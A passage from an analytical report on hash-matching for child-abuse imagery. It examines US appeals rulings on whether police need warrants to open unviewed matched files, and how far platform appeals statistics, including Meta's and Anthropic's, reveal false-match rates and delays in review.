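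The law also gives companies a reason to report doubtful matches. They can be fined for knowingly failing to make a required report, but they usually aren't liable if a required report turns out to be wrong. In 2026, the Fourth Circuit read the duty to report "apparent" CSAM as covering pictures that only seem to qualify. The law firm ZwillGen welcomed this broad reading because it protects companies' discretion to report. The reading may well help catch offenders, but it weakens companies' incentive to look at a picture before reporting it.

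### Court rulings on unviewed matches

American appeals courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open a matched file that no company employee has viewed. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. Under the private-search doctrine, the police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant if they learn nothing significant beyond what that party found. The dispute is over whether matching a file's hash counts as searching the file.

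The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) holds that an exact match does count, as the Fifth and Sixth Circuits had already decided. A Google employee had once viewed the same file in another account, and the court reasoned that the computer had merely recognised the file. The court relied on undisputed testimony that two files with the same hash are the same file.

That testimony is sound for accidental matches, but it is incomplete for deliberate attacks. The hash in the case appears to have been MD5, but nobody presented evidence to the court about colliding files like those Citizen Lab made to test WeChat. The Eleventh Circuit also cited an error rate of one in 50 billion that another court had accepted. This matches the disputed claim about PhotoDNA, which a judge could not use to assess MD5.

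The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require police to get a warrant before opening matched files that the provider's staff have not viewed. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit said that a match may well justify a warrant but does not replace looking at the file. The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026) concerned 156 matched files, of which Google's staff had opened 31. The court had no evidence of how often Google's hash matched different files, and Google stated that its system found "exact or very similar" images. The court ruled that the police should have obtained a warrant before opening unviewed files, but upheld the conviction because the later evidence was only remotely connected to that search.

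The most important question for perceptual-hash lists, whether an inexact match can count as a private search, is still open. Google's video-matching software in *Johnson* could flag modified copies and videos that only partly matched a listed one. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search. It declined to decide the question and upheld the conviction on other grounds.

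None of these three 2026 appeals involved an innocent file, so they did not test what happens after a false match. A warrant requirement would not undo a ban, and a judge might grant the warrant based on the match alone. But the rulings give companies a practical reason to review files, because the police can generally open a file without a warrant if an employee has already viewed it.

### What appeals figures can show

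According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, Meta reported a false-positive rate of 0.12% for 2024, counted after appeals. They consider this consistent with their own estimates for PhotoDNA. The comparison is doubtful because their estimates are shares of all images in a collection, while Meta's rate, since it was counted after appeals, is probably a share of the content that Meta acted on. If so, the rate also leaves out wrongly flagged users who did not appeal or whose appeals failed. For example, if one in 20 wrongly flagged users won an appeal, the true share of wrong decisions would be 2.4%.

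Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals for July to December 2025. The successful appeals equal about one in 31 of those filed and about 0.12% of bans. The match with Meta's figure is a coincidence, since Anthropic's numbers cover every kind of ban, including bans for using Claude in unsupported countries.

These figures provide almost no evidence about hash matching. If each of the 5,005 pieces of content that Anthropic reported to NCMEC in those months had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up only 0.35% of the total. Even if all of them were wrong, the overall reversal rate would barely change unless the users appealed successfully.

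To show whether review works, a developer would need to publish how many matches came from hash lists alone and how many of those its reviewers confirmed, with exact and perceptual matches counted separately. The number of confirmed matches later reversed would show some of the reviewers' mistakes, and an independent check of a random sample could find errors that nobody appealed. If the check found no mistakes among 1,000 confirmed matches, the error rate would probably be below 0.3%.

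How soon reviewers check a match matters as much as how accurately they judge it. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 matches from different accounts, and reviewers at each find that 100 are false. One company reviews every match before acting, so none of those 100 users loses access. The other bans the accounts immediately and reviews the matches three weeks later, so 100 innocent users are locked out for three weeks. The two companies would publish the same totals, and readers could see the difference only if the companies also disclosed how long review took and whether they had banned or reported users before it.
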